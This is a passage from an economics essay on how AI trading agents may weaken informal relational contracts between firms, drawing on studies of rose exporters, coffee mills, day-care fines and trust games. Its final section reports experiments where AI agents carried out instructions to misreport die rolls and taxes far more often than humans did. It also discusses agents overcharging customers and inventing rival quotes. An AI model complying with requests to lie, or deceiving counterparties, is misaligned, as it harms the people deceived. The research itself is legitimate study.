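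In Kranton's model, whether people end up trading in the market or with regular partners therefore depends on how they started. If the market starts out large enough, nobody can sustain personal exchange and everyone ends up in the market. If enough people start out with regular partners, the market works badly, so more people look for partners of their own. Either outcome can last even when the other would be better for everyone. Personal exchange is efficient when goods are close substitutes, and the market is efficient when people need many specialized things.

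Kranton applied the model to two places. The anthropologist John Yellen reported that the !Kung of southern Africa gave up reciprocal exchange when they encountered the market economy of Botswana. Markets let people who broke a promise get goods elsewhere, and offered new goods that no partner could make. In Cairo, Diane Singerman found people using personal connections to get jobs, housing and everyday goods because these were hard to get as a stranger. They were hard to get partly because so many other people were using connections.

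In the Cairo case, people without connections do badly, so a tool that helped strangers trade could improve things for many people even if it ended some existing relationships. The model also suggests that the change could be sudden. If agents made searching easier, the first firms to drop their old suppliers would give everyone else more potential trading partners, and that might end relationships that easier searching alone had not.

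Kranton raised the case of technology that widens a buyer's choice of suppliers. A buyer who can easily find another supplier has less reason to treat the current one well, and a supplier who knows this will be less willing to buy equipment that suits only that buyer. Whether this does harm depends on how much the tailored equipment was worth. A dress company loses little if its thread supplier stops making special efforts, because thread is much the same everywhere, but it could lose a lot if its sewing shop stops learning how its fabrics behave.

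### Roses, coffee and diamonds

Kenyan rose exporters offer a good test of the theory because they have no formal contracts. *The Value of Relational Contracts*, a study of these exporters, describes how they sell both to regular foreign buyers and on a spot market, so an exporter can see every day what it gives up by staying loyal to its regular buyers.

Economists can use this inequality to infer the minimum value of a relationship. Suppose a grower could earn $4,000 more by selling this week's roses on the spot market but ships them to its regular buyer. The relationship must then be worth at least $4,000 to the grower. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2010), in *The Value of Relationships*, used this reasoning to calculate a minimum value for each relationship. They then found that when an outbreak of ethnic violence suddenly cut the supply of flowers and exporters couldn't satisfy every buyer,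 the exporters prioritized their most valuable relationships.

The published version, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), reports that the value of a relationship limited how much the two sides traded, as the inequality implies. A buyer and an exporter can't safely promise each other more than they would lose by falling out. Macchiavello and Morjaria also found that this value rose with the age of the relationship, but that deliveries during the violence were higher in relationships of middling age than in new or old ones.

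A simple enforcement model can't explain that pattern, since the oldest relationships were worth the most and should have had the best service. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain it with reputation, meaning the buyer's beliefs about how reliable the exporter is. A new relationship isn't yet worth much sacrifice. After a few years, the exporter has a valuable relationship to lose and still needs to convince the buyer that it is reliable. A very old customer is unlikely to change its opinion after one bad month. The dress company may be similarly patient with the sewing shop after ten years of working together, provided that whoever now does the buying knows about those years.

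*Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2021), a later paper by the same two economists, examines what happens when the fallback improves. Coffee mills and the farmers who supply them rely on informal promises, which a farmer can break more easily when another mill is nearby. Because mills choose where to locate, simply comparing places with many and few mills would be misleading. Macchiavello and Morjaria therefore isolated the effect of competition by using an engineering model of where mills could suitably be built. Mills with more competition used fewer relational contracts and performed worse. An additional competing mill also left farmers worse off, although it gave them another place to sell. These results are a real-market example of the last row of the table.

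Diamond dealers have many possible partners and still keep their promises, as Lisa Bernstein described in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Dealers in New York settle disputes through their club's private arbitration. If a dealer doesn't pay what the arbitrators award, the club tells diamond exchanges in other countries. An honest dealer can therefore choose among a great many partners, but one known to cheat has few left. The table uses a single number for the fallback of a firm that leaves honestly and the fallback of a firm that cheats, but only the second has to be low for the promise to hold.

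### What AI agents do to each term

| Change | Term it affects | Effect on informal promises |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper search and contracting with strangers | Raises the fallback | Weakens them |
| Constant comparison with outside prices | Makes more temptations visible | Weakens them |
| Faster inspection of work | Shortens the time a cheat can profit | Strengthens them |
| Lasting records of conduct | Lower a cheat's fallback | Strengthen them |
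| Identities that are cheap to replace | Limit what a cheat can lose | Weaken them |
| Objectives that count only current results | Lower δ | Weaken them |
| Frequent replacement of agents or models | Lowers δ | Weakens them |

There is a strong case that the fallback will rise. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to cut transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that such costs shape how people organize business. An agent can collect many quotes at once and, since it costs little to run, keep many negotiations going for months. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts haggling in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027.

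They don't discuss relational contracts, but their argument applies to them. If the dress company's agent regularly gets new quotes from a dozen shops, the company can leave its usual shop the same day. The shop's agent can do the same with customers. As those options improve, the gain from staying together shrinks. In the example, a rise from 3 to 5 was enough to end the relationship.

Private quotes create another problem because the shop can't see how good the company's other options have become. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyzes the case where an employer knows how good its fallback is but the worker doesn't. If the employer sets the terms, it wants to understate its fallback so that the worker trusts it to pay a large bonus, which it then wants to refuse to pay. If the worker sets the terms, the employer wants to overstate its fallback to get a better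 deal. A shop that suspects the company's agent of holding many quotes may trust the company's promises less, even when the company means to keep them.

Agents may not raise the fallback as much as easier search suggests. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, although many economists expected it to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as search tools improved, so they still had reason to limit their searching. Agents remove that obstacle, but sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare. Messages that take little effort to send can also overwhelm a market. Job seekers who use AI to write applications, for example, can send employers so many that good candidates become hard to pick out. If every sewing shop in New York received hundreds of automated requests for quotes each morning, many might stop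 answering strangers and place more value on customers they had served for ten years.

How good the fallback is also depends on what the firm is buying. An agent can compare zipper prices across many suppliers, but it can't find out how well an unfamiliar shop will handle a difficult silk without a trial order. Until agents can judge quality in advance, easier search will mostly improve the fallback for standard goods, where close relationships were already worth less.

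### Quicker discovery and longer memory

Agents can strengthen promises by checking the work. In the example, the company discovered careless finishing at once. Suppose instead that it finds out only when customers complain, so a shop can skimp for two months before losing the relationship. Suppose also that the company pays in advance and the shop receives all of the monthly gain of 3, which gives the shop the strongest possible reason to behave. The shop then gains 4 + 4δ by skimping, and its loss starts a month later. The smallest δ that works rises from 0.57 to about 0.76. An agent that photographed and measured every delivery could bring it back down to 0.57 without the company adding any clauses to the contract.

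Records also help keep informal promises. Much of what two firms know about each other is known only by the people who do the buying and selling, and the firms can lose it when those people leave. An agent's log could preserve the favors, the rush jobs and the month when the shop stopped to call about bad fabric. It could also spread news of cheating to other firms much faster than gossip does.

Shared records could offset some of the harm from easier search. In the case where the joint fallback had risen to 5, suppose each firm's share is 2.5, but a firm known to have cheated could get only 1.5. The temptation to cheat depends on the sum of what each firm would get after cheating, which would be 3 again, so the promise would hold at a δ of 4/7. A firm that left honestly would still get 2.5. The agents would have given both firms better options while making cheating less profitable, much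 as the diamond clubs do. This works only if the record is accurate and stays attached to the firm that earned it.

### Horizons and identities

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models what happens when buyer and seller both delegate their decisions to agents. The seller's pricing agent estimates how much a customer values a product. The customer's buying agent makes its own estimate and sets a cap, the highest price it will accept. An offer above the cap damages the relationship even if the buying agent rejects it, because it shows that the seller was willing to overcharge. The buyer may simply have told its agent to search more widely after such an offer, so the damage, as Xie notes, needn't involve any feelings in the software.

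Xie illustrates the temptation with a pricing agent whose data suggest an eager customer. The agent can ask about 1.29, which the buying agent will accept whatever its own data show, or about 2.36, which the buying agent will accept 74 percent of the time, for an average of about 1.74. A pricing agent that cares only about this sale asks for 2.36, while one that puts enough weight on later sales asks for 1.29. For weights in between, the price it asks depends on how damaged the relationship already is.

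Xie proves that the seller will choose the lower price when the future business that price protects is worth at least as much as the extra revenue today, the same comparison as in the sewing shop example. The paper is pure theory, but it cites a field experiment by Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester that suggests the future losses can be substantial. Among customers who had recently paid more for an item that the seller later discounted, those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8 percent fewer orders over the next 28 months. The effect was largest among the firm's best customers.

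A person's δ depends mostly on temperament and circumstances, but somebody chooses an agent's δ, perhaps without noticing. The dress company may hope to work with the sewing shop for another ten years, but if it rewards its agent for this month's savings, the agent will act as if there were no next month. Xie makes the same point about pricing: an agent trained only on its current margin leaves out the cost of losing the customer later. More data about customers would make it better at overcharging them. A firm could also choose a long horizon, and its agent might then be more patient with suppliers than a purchasing manager worried about a year-end bonus.

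The prospect of future business is a weak deterrent if a cheat can easily start again under a new name. Xie shows that the penalty for breaking a promise can't exceed the cost of replacing one's identity. In the dress example, cheating gains 4 in total. If either firm could get a clean identity for 1, the threat of losing future business would shrink to 1 for that firm, however patient it was. A sewing shop with a building, machines and staff can't easily change its identity, but a seller that exists only as software and an account might do so in minutes. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that one operator can create many false identities, and that these may be harder to spot once agents do most of the trading. Tying agents to lasting identities is a matter of market rules.

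Xie also lists model updates among the things that make an agent's past conduct a less reliable guide to its future conduct. Suppose the sewing shop has learned over two years that the company's agent pays promptly and shares the cost of spoiled fabric. If the company then installs a new model, its record is unchanged, but the shop no longer knows what the agent will do the next time fabric puckers and has to treat part of the relationship as new. Human buyers leave their jobs too, but rarely all at once, whereas one update could replace the buyer at thousands of firms overnight.

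### A market made of agents

*Diagon*, an experimental market built by Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), shows what agents do when they trade repeatedly. Over 24 rounds, 25 agents running on five models, including DeepSeek v3.2, GPT 5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, hired one another for real computer tasks such as analyzing data and editing documents. Agents bid for each job in secret. The winner was guaranteed half its price, and the agent that hired it looked at the work before deciding whether to pay the other half. That second half is the promised payment b from the sewing shop example, and no court enforced it.

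Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Agents could look up how the others had behaved in earlier deals.

The agents formed two-way relationships without being told to. If one agent hired another, the second was far more likely to hire the first than the roughly 8 percent expected by chance. Agents with a record of paying in full tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.438. Among jobs where the work was objectively adequate, 14 percent of contractors received less than 95 percent of their bid. Some of this underpayment was probably due to poor judgment, since the agents had trouble evaluating work of middling quality.

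Liu and colleagues conclude that agents sought out trusted partners and that reputation helped overcome the temptation to underpay. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. Agents had different skills, so a coder and a data analyst might have hired each other repeatedly because each could do work the other couldn't. A skilled agent could also afford to pay in full, so wealth might have led to a good record as well as resulted from one. Liu and colleagues don't report a version of the market without payment records, which would have helped separate these possibilities.

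One version of the experiment tested faster turnover by removing three agents from the market every three rounds, six times the usual rate. Both the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. The inequality predicts this if agents that don't expect to last stop taking future business into account. Still, the shorter horizon may not be the whole explanation. If removal were random, an agent would have about a 96 percent chance of surviving each round, far more than the sewing shop and the dress company needed. But the market removed the poorest agents, which had the most reason to take short-term gains, and constant copying of the richest also changed the mix of models and skills.

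Telling agents which family of models they were dealing with had the largest effect. Trade between families collapsed as agents turned to partners from their own family, and neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved. The agents could already see one another's payment records, so designers of a market with durable trader identities have to decide carefully what those identities reveal.

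## How explicit incentives and controls can weaken voluntary cooperation

An agent that photographs and measures every delivery makes careless finishing less profitable, so a sewing shop that cared only about money would take more care. But one contractor in Uzzi's study kept up his quality for a customer who was leaving for Asia, even though he had no money to gain by it. A shop like his might see the inspections as a sign of distrust. It might also conclude that the customer is now paying only for dresses that pass inspection, and that it owes the customer nothing more, such as a phone call about puckering fabric.

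*Crowding out* is a fall in voluntary cooperation caused by an explicit incentive or control. Trading agents make incentives and controls easy to apply, since software can score every delivery, charge for every late one and price every favor. The erosion claim depends partly on whether firms that use these tools lose cooperation they used to get for free.

### From blood donation to economic theory

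The modern argument began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social scientist Richard Titmuss defended voluntary blood donation and warned that explicit payment could give people a "market mentality" and undermine their reasons for giving. Few economists believed him. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) think those doubts were reasonable at the time, because there was little hard evidence that generosity or a sense of duty had much effect on economic behavior, and even less that payment weakened them.

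Psychologists meanwhile found a similar effect in children. Some who had painted enthusiastically without a reward stopped after experimenters offered them one. In a later experiment, children under two eagerly helped an adult get an out-of-reach object, but they helped 40 percent less often after experimenters gave them a toy for helping. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey brought this idea into economics in *Not Just for the Money* (1997), arguing that outside rewards and controls can displace a person's own reasons for acting.

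Bowles and Polanía-Reyes dropped economists' usual assumption that incentives and other motives simply add up, so that a bonus has the same effect on a generous person as on a selfish one. In their framework, an incentive has a direct effect, because it changes what an action costs or pays, and an indirect effect, because it changes people's other motives for the action. A negative indirect effect is called crowding out. A positive one is called crowding in, and it makes the incentive more effective than the money alone would be.

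### The presence of an incentive and its size

An incentive can affect people's motives just by being there, or in proportion to how large it is. Suppose the dress company needs a rush job, and the sewing shop's goodwill is strong enough that it will put up with $100 worth of trouble for no extra pay. The company offers a bonus of s dollars. A simplified version of the formula in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes gives the trouble that the shop will accept as

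T = s + g(1 + c + ms).

Here g is the shop's goodwill without a bonus, c is the proportional change in goodwill from offering any bonus, and m is the further change for each dollar of bonus. Without a bonus, T equals g, or $100.

The table compares three shops. The first shop's goodwill doesn't change. The second loses 40 percent of its goodwill as soon as the company mentions money (c = −0.4, m = 0). The third loses 50 cents of goodwill for every dollar offered (c = 0, m = −0.005).

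| Bonus | Goodwill unaffected | Presence of a bonus costs $40 | Each dollar costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $20 | $120 | $80 | $110 |
| $40 | $140 | $100 | $120 |
| $100 | $200 | $160 | $150 |

If offering any bonus reduces goodwill by a fixed amount, a small bonus is worse than none, and the company has to pay $40 just to restore the shop's original willingness. If each dollar of bonus instead removes fifty cents' worth of goodwill, a bonus always helps, but only half as much as expected. If each dollar removes more than a dollar's worth, every increase in the bonus makes the shop less willing.

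The last row shows why crowding out is easy to miss. A $100 bonus makes all three shops more willing than before, so a manager would say it had worked. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this a common misreading of experiments. The right comparison is with the $200 the bonus would have achieved if goodwill had stayed the same, but a firm seldom knows that figure.

Because c and m multiply g, people with the most goodwill also lose the most of it. Three experiments that measured people's values separately from their response to incentives found this pattern. A stranger has little goodwill toward the dress company, so a schedule of bonuses and fines reduces it only slightly. The same schedule could reduce goodwill much more at a shop the company has used for ten years.

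Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala found both effects in an experiment where 192 German students contributed to a shared project. Without a bonus, the payoffs would have led a selfish person to contribute 25 units, but the students gave an average of 37. A small bonus for the highest contributor made no significant difference. A large one raised the average to 53, barely more than the 50 that selfish people would have given with that bonus. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes calculate from these results that having a bonus at all removed 21 percent of the students' voluntary contribution, and that each further unit of bonus had 26 percent less effect than it would have had if it didn't weaken voluntary cooperation. Their calculation assumes a straight line between two bonus levels, so the percentages are more an illustration than a measurement.

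### When a favor becomes a purchase

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late over 20 weeks. The centers closed at four, and a teacher had to stay when parents were late. The contract gave the closing time but specified no consequence for missing it. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for being more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The six centers dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

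| Average late arrivals per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness at the fined centers rose for three or four weeks, settled at about twice its old level, and stayed there after the fine was removed. It increased at all six centers.

One explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw the teacher's help. Before the fine, they saw a teacher who stayed late as being kind, and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. Once there was a fine, they saw her as providing a service at a set price, and felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes group this with other cases of "moral disengagement", in which an incentive leads people to treat a situation as business and set their ethics aside. This doesn't by itself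 explain why parents kept coming late after the fine was removed, so Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm: "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

Gneezy and Rustichini's other main explanation assumes that everyone is selfish and doesn't involve norms. Because the contract was incomplete, parents couldn't be sure what would happen if they were late too often, and the center might even have expelled the child. They learned from the fine that the owner's worst response was a charge of 10 shekels. Removing the fine didn't make the owner look tougher, so parents had no reason to become punctual again. This explanation fits the figures just as well, and Gneezy and Rustichini couldn't rule out either one, so the most famous example of crowding out may have a different cause.

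For a firm that uses a trading agent, the explanation based on information is more worrying, because it would apply even to a supplier that acts purely on calculation. Suppose the sewing shop could make $300 by delivering the dresses late and serving another customer first. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this would end a relationship worth $2,000, an expected loss of $400, so it delivers on time. The company's agent then announces a $100 fee for late delivery. If the shop still sees the same risk to the relationship, its expected loss rises to $500. If it takes the fee to be the whole penalty, its expected loss falls to $100, less than the $300 gain, and it delivers late. An agent that publishes a full list of charges may therefore lead suppliers to conclude that they risk nothing beyond those charges.

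A large enough fine would surely reduce lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American day-care centers announce a large charge that grows with the length of the delay, and that these centers seem to have few late parents. They also describe another of their experiments, in which a small payment backfired, as the small fine had. They paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and promised some of them an additional amount for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel did worse than those offered one or three shekels, and worse even than those offered nothing extra.

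It is unclear how far the day-care result generalizes. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues surveyed people recruited online about how they would behave in the parents' position. In the initial results, fines reduced the lateness people anticipated, and the survey found no sign of the change in moral attitudes that the original explanation requires. A survey is a weak test of this, because people imagining a day-care center can't learn over three weeks how much lateness its owner will tolerate. Still, the original study covered only ten centers in one part of one city, and one small fine. It shows that a fine can backfire but gives little idea of how often this happens.

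### When an incentive reveals distrust or greed

In 2003, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed the idea that people who face an incentive can try to work out why someone introduced it. A bonus may suggest that the task is unpleasant, and a penalty may suggest that the person who set it expects cheating. Bénabou and Tirole later added that incentives make it harder for onlookers to judge motives. If the sewing shop takes a rush job for nothing, other firms can see that it is a generous partner, but if it takes the same job for a bonus, they may think it did so for the money. A shop that cares about its reputation then gains less from being helpful.

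Fehr and Rockenbach, in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, tested how people respond to a threat. They anonymously paired students at the University of Bonn as investor and trustee for a single game, and gave each student 10 units of money. The investor could send any amount to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled it. The investor also said how much he wanted back, but the trustee could return any amount or nothing. If the investor sent all 10 and the trustee returned 20 of the resulting 30, both ended with 20.

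In one version, the investor could also threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than the investor had asked for. The investor decided in advance whether to make the threat, and the trustee knew the decision. Trustees returned less when they faced the threat, and they returned the most when the investor could have made it but chose not to. If trustees were selfish, the threat would have increased returns, because they would have returned up to 4 units to avoid the fine and nothing otherwise.

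Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, ran the game in Costa Rica to compare 126 students with 76 chief executives from the coffee-milling business. The executives played for ten times as much money as the students. The table gives the share of the tripled money that people returned.

| Players | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but waived |
|---|---|---|---|
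| German students | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Costa Rican students | 31.6% | 34.9% | 52.9% |
| Costa Rican executives | 44.1% | 32.7% | 61.4% |

Investors who threatened a fine earned less than those who waived it. German investors who made the threat ended with an average of 9.2 units, less than the 10 they would have kept by sending nothing, while those who waived the fine ended with 13.8. Among the executives, the corresponding figures were 10.0 and 16.5. Part of the difference arose because investors who waived the fine also sent more money. But when Fehr and Rockenbach held constant both the amount sent and the amount asked for, the threat still reduced what trustees returned by about 4.6 units.

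The Costa Rican students, however, returned slightly more under threat than when no fine was available, so the threat did not clearly reduce their cooperation. In all three groups, investors who waived the fine received much larger returns than those who threatened it. The evidence that people reward visible trust is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they resent a threat, although only 43 investors across the three groups waived the fine.

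The size of the investor's request also mattered. When investors asked for a share that would leave them no better off than the trustee, a threat lowered the German students' returns from 43 to 35 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When investors asked for more, trustees returned 60 percent if the investor waived the fine and 22 percent if he threatened it, and nearly half of those under threat returned nothing. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that people mainly object to a penalty when someone is using it to take an unfair share. An agent that charges a shop a late fee to cover the cost of the delay may do little harm, but one that uses the fee to force an extra discount may lose the shop's cooperation entirely.

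Most investors made the threat anyway, including 61 percent of the executives. They may not have known that it would backfire. To check, Fehr and Rockenbach repeated the German game with 50 new pairs, after showing the investors charts of how earlier trustees had responded. About two-thirds of these investors still made the threat. The researchers take this as evidence that people want to see cheats punished and will pay for it.

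### When people resist control

People may also resent a control because it leaves them less free, whatever they think of the person who imposed it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this control aversion. Psychologists found that close supervision and arbitrary deadlines spoil an enjoyable activity much as payment does, although neither involves paying for the activity.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested control in an experiment published in 2006. One player decided how much to give another, at his own expense. Beforehand, the recipient could either require a minimum or leave the amount up to him. On average, people gave less when the recipient required a minimum, even though a selfish person would give nothing without one. Falk and Kosfeld thought this was because the givers felt distrusted.

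A required minimum forces selfish people to contribute something, but it also leads some generous people to contribute only what is required. Suppose that half the workers in a sewing shop would do 30 minutes of careful finishing on each batch without supervision, and half would do none. The average is 15 minutes. If the customer requires ten minutes and all the generous workers cut back to exactly ten, the average falls to ten. If only half of the generous workers cut back, the average stays at 15, because the selfish workers now do ten minutes each. Whether a minimum raises the average therefore depends on the mix of people and on how high the minimum is. A requirement of 20 minutes would raise the average even if everyone did only what was required.

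Other researchers have since reproduced the drop in giving. One experiment that let the players reach informal agreements found the same drop, except when the minimum applied to both sides. This suggests that people object more to being singled out by rules than to rules in general. The dress company's agent might therefore be able to time the shop's deliveries without giving offense, as long as it also times the company's payments and the shop can see the results.

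### When incentives strengthen cooperation

Incentives often work much as economics textbooks predict, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite the effect of pay on the work of American windshield installers and Tunisian sharecroppers as examples. Incentives can also work better than predicted. In an experiment run by Juan Camilo Cárdenas, Colombian villagers decided how much to take from a shared resource, much as they did in real life. With no penalty, they took 44 percent less than a selfish person would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 percent less than a selfish person facing the same fine would have. Raising the fine made almost no further difference, so the villagers weren't responding to its cost. Cárdenas thought that having a fine at all had alerted them to what they stood to lose as a group.

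The Colombian villagers and the Haifa parents both faced a small fine for taking advantage of others, but it had opposite effects. One difference is that the villagers' fine was evidently meant to protect something they all shared, whereas the parents' fine went to the owner, and the teacher who had to stay late got none of it. The contrast also fits experiments in which group members can pay to fine those who don't contribute. Such fines raise cooperation, and Fehr and Rockenbach think this is because people regard them as morally legitimate, since the punisher bears a cost for everyone's benefit.

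The description of an incentive can matter as much as its amount. Fehr and List mention an experiment in which an employer either paid a bonus to workers who met a standard or paid a higher wage and cut it for those who didn't. The two arrangements paid the same, but workers put in much less effort when the employer described it as a pay cut. In a looser comparison, hospital stays got longer after Norway introduced fines meant to shorten them, while England greatly shortened stays with a policy designed to make hospital managers feel pride or shame.

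Incentives strengthened cooperation in about 31 percent of the 50 experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed. Of the possible reasons for crowding out, reframing fitted the largest share of experiments, at 49 percent, followed by bad news about the person who set the incentive, at 29 percent, and resistance to control, at 25 percent. These percentages are rough, because many experiments fitted more than one explanation and few had been designed to tell them apart. They also don't show how common crowding out is in ordinary business, because nearly all the experiments involve sharing or helping, where there is some generosity to lose. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that such experiments reveal little about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms. Psychologists have pooled many experiments on rewards and motivation in meta-analyses, but Fehr and List point out that this research doesn't involve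 trust.

An incentive is therefore most likely to backfire when it is small, one side imposes it for its own gain, and the other side was already cooperating willingly. It is more likely to help when it is large, when it applies to everyone or protects something shared, or when there was little cooperation to begin with. The risk is greatest in close relationships like the one between the dress company and the sewing shop, and small for a buyer of standard zippers.

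### What carries over to trading agents

Software may have no goodwill to lose, so if the company's agent charges the shop's agent a late fee, the shop's agent may simply factor the fee into its calculations. Crowding out, as used here, happens to people, such as the shop owner who pays the fee, the seamstress whose stitching the camera scores, or the salesperson who opens an itemized offer. How rewards used in training affect a model's conduct is a separate matter.

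Some incentives crowd out cooperation because people take them as a sign that somebody distrusts them, but other reasons for crowding out don't depend on there being a person behind the incentive. In most of the experiments on reframing and control aversion, the experimenter set the incentive, so people had no opponent whose motives they could resent. A price list can turn favors into purchases no matter who wrote it, which makes itemized offers particularly risky. Suppose the shop's agent, trying to be helpful, starts quoting $40 for each rush job that the shop used to do as a favor. The company's staff had been asking for one only in emergencies, because they didn't want to impose. At $40, they may ask for one every week, and the shop could find that the fee is too low to make up for the lost evenings.

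Crowding out differs from the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which a contractor neglects whatever earns no bonus. Either could lead a shop scored on its stitching to stop calling about bad fabric. In their model, the contractor has only shifted his effort to the work that earns the bonus, and he would shift it back if the bonus ended. Crowding out can reduce even the behavior that the incentive targets, as happened with punctuality in Haifa, and the loss can outlast the incentive. A firm that tried an agent's scoring system for a few months could not assume that turning it off would restore the old relationship.

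Either way, the cost can be larger than it looks. Suppose inspection by camera saves the dress company $600 a month by preventing careless finishing. Suppose bad fabric also arrives about once a year, and the shop's phone call then saves 500 dresses that cost $24 each. The call is worth $12,000 a year, or $1,000 a month, so the camera pays for itself only if the chance that it stops the shop from calling is below 60 percent. For most of the year, the company would see the savings but no sign of the loss.

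Agents might avoid some mistakes that people make. Most investors in the trust games threatened a fine although it cost them money, and many did so even after seeing the evidence. An agent that had no desire to punish cheats, and whose objective counted what the other side gave back, could learn to waive the fine. Waiving it would then be profitable even for an agent that only maximized its principal's earnings. But the agent would need to have the penalty available and visibly decline to use it, because people returned more in that case than when there was no penalty. A principal gives up that advantage if it tells its agent to waive nothing for fear that a court will later treat each waiver as a change to the contract.

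There is very little direct evidence on how incentives set by AI managers, inspectors and buyers affect cooperation. People set the incentives in all the experiments described here, most of which are more than 15 years old, so applying the results to AI is an inference. The main uncertainty is how people interpret an incentive that comes from software. Waiving a fine may have earned so much in the trust games because a person had chosen to take a risk. If an agent doesn't charge a late fee, the shop owner can't easily tell whether the company's owner decided to trust him, the agent calculated that waiving the fee would be profitable, or nobody had switched the fee on.

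## How people behave when they trade through or with a machine

The shop owner who can't tell why nobody charged him a late fee is dealing with an agent, while the owner of the dress company is acting through one. The erosion claim depends on the assumption that each will treat the other worse than he would over the telephone. Either change could happen without the other, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

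### How delegation spreads responsibility

People used intermediaries for unpleasant business long before software could fill that role. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) describes research finding that drug companies prefer to raise prices steeply through another firm, and that consumers get less angry at this than when the companies raise prices themselves.

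People can find it easier to be selfish through an intermediary. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber that used a version of the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how much money to give someone who has no say. When people could choose an agent to decide for them, they tended to choose one who would give very little, and donations fell. Those who would have felt bad about giving nothing themselves could leave that decision to the agent.

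An intermediary can also take the blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let a "boss" either delegate to a deputy or choose for himself between an equal split and one that favored him and the deputy at the expense of two other people. Those two could then pay to punish whoever they held responsible. When the boss delegated and the deputy chose the unequal split, they mostly punished the deputy.

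It's harder to guess whom a supplier would blame if the deputy were software. The shop's owner can't punish an agent, so he might hold the dress company's owner fully responsible, or he might accept that "the system" had set the price and blame nobody.

### What people ask a machine to do

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2 and so on, so they could earn more by inflating the numbers. People's behavior in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

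In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program. Some of those who delegated wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as reporting a 2 as a 2. Others chose one of three sets of examples to train the program, and the rest set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, of 801 people, made delegation optional and got nearly the same results.

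| How people reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who cheats by writing rules has to write down the lie, while someone who sets the dial can ask for profit and leave the lying to the machine. Telling an agent to "get the lowest price at acceptable quality" is more like setting the dial than writing rules. The owner of the dress company never has to tell his agent to invent a rival quote, and he may never learn that it did.

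The figure for the dial probably overstates how many people wanted to cheat. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so if everyone had set it at random, about 14 percent would have been honest, almost exactly what the researchers observed. They found the same pattern in the reported numbers themselves, but careless settings would raise those numbers too. It makes little difference to a counterparty whether the owner wanted the agent to lie or set the dial without thinking.

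People now mostly give agents instructions in ordinary language, and Köbis and colleagues tested this next. They had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and an AI agent. The writers judged that about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, while outside raters put the share at 40 percent. The researchers found no evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more than they asked the human. In a similar experiment, where people reported income and paid a 35 percent tax to the Red Cross, they asked the AI for slightly more cheating: on average, they wanted it to declare 82.9 percent of their income, compared with 85 percent for a human agent.

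Human and AI agents differed much more. When instructed to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of the time across the two tasks, although they earned more by obeying. The AI agents obeyed about 95 percent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so it wasn't caused by differences in how people worded their requests.

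A purchasing manager who won't lie to a supplier for her boss is therefore an informal safeguard. Replacing her with a machine could increase dishonesty even if the boss's instructions stay the same. The boss may also choose an agent because it will lie. In an additional study, people who chose agents based on their past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest people.

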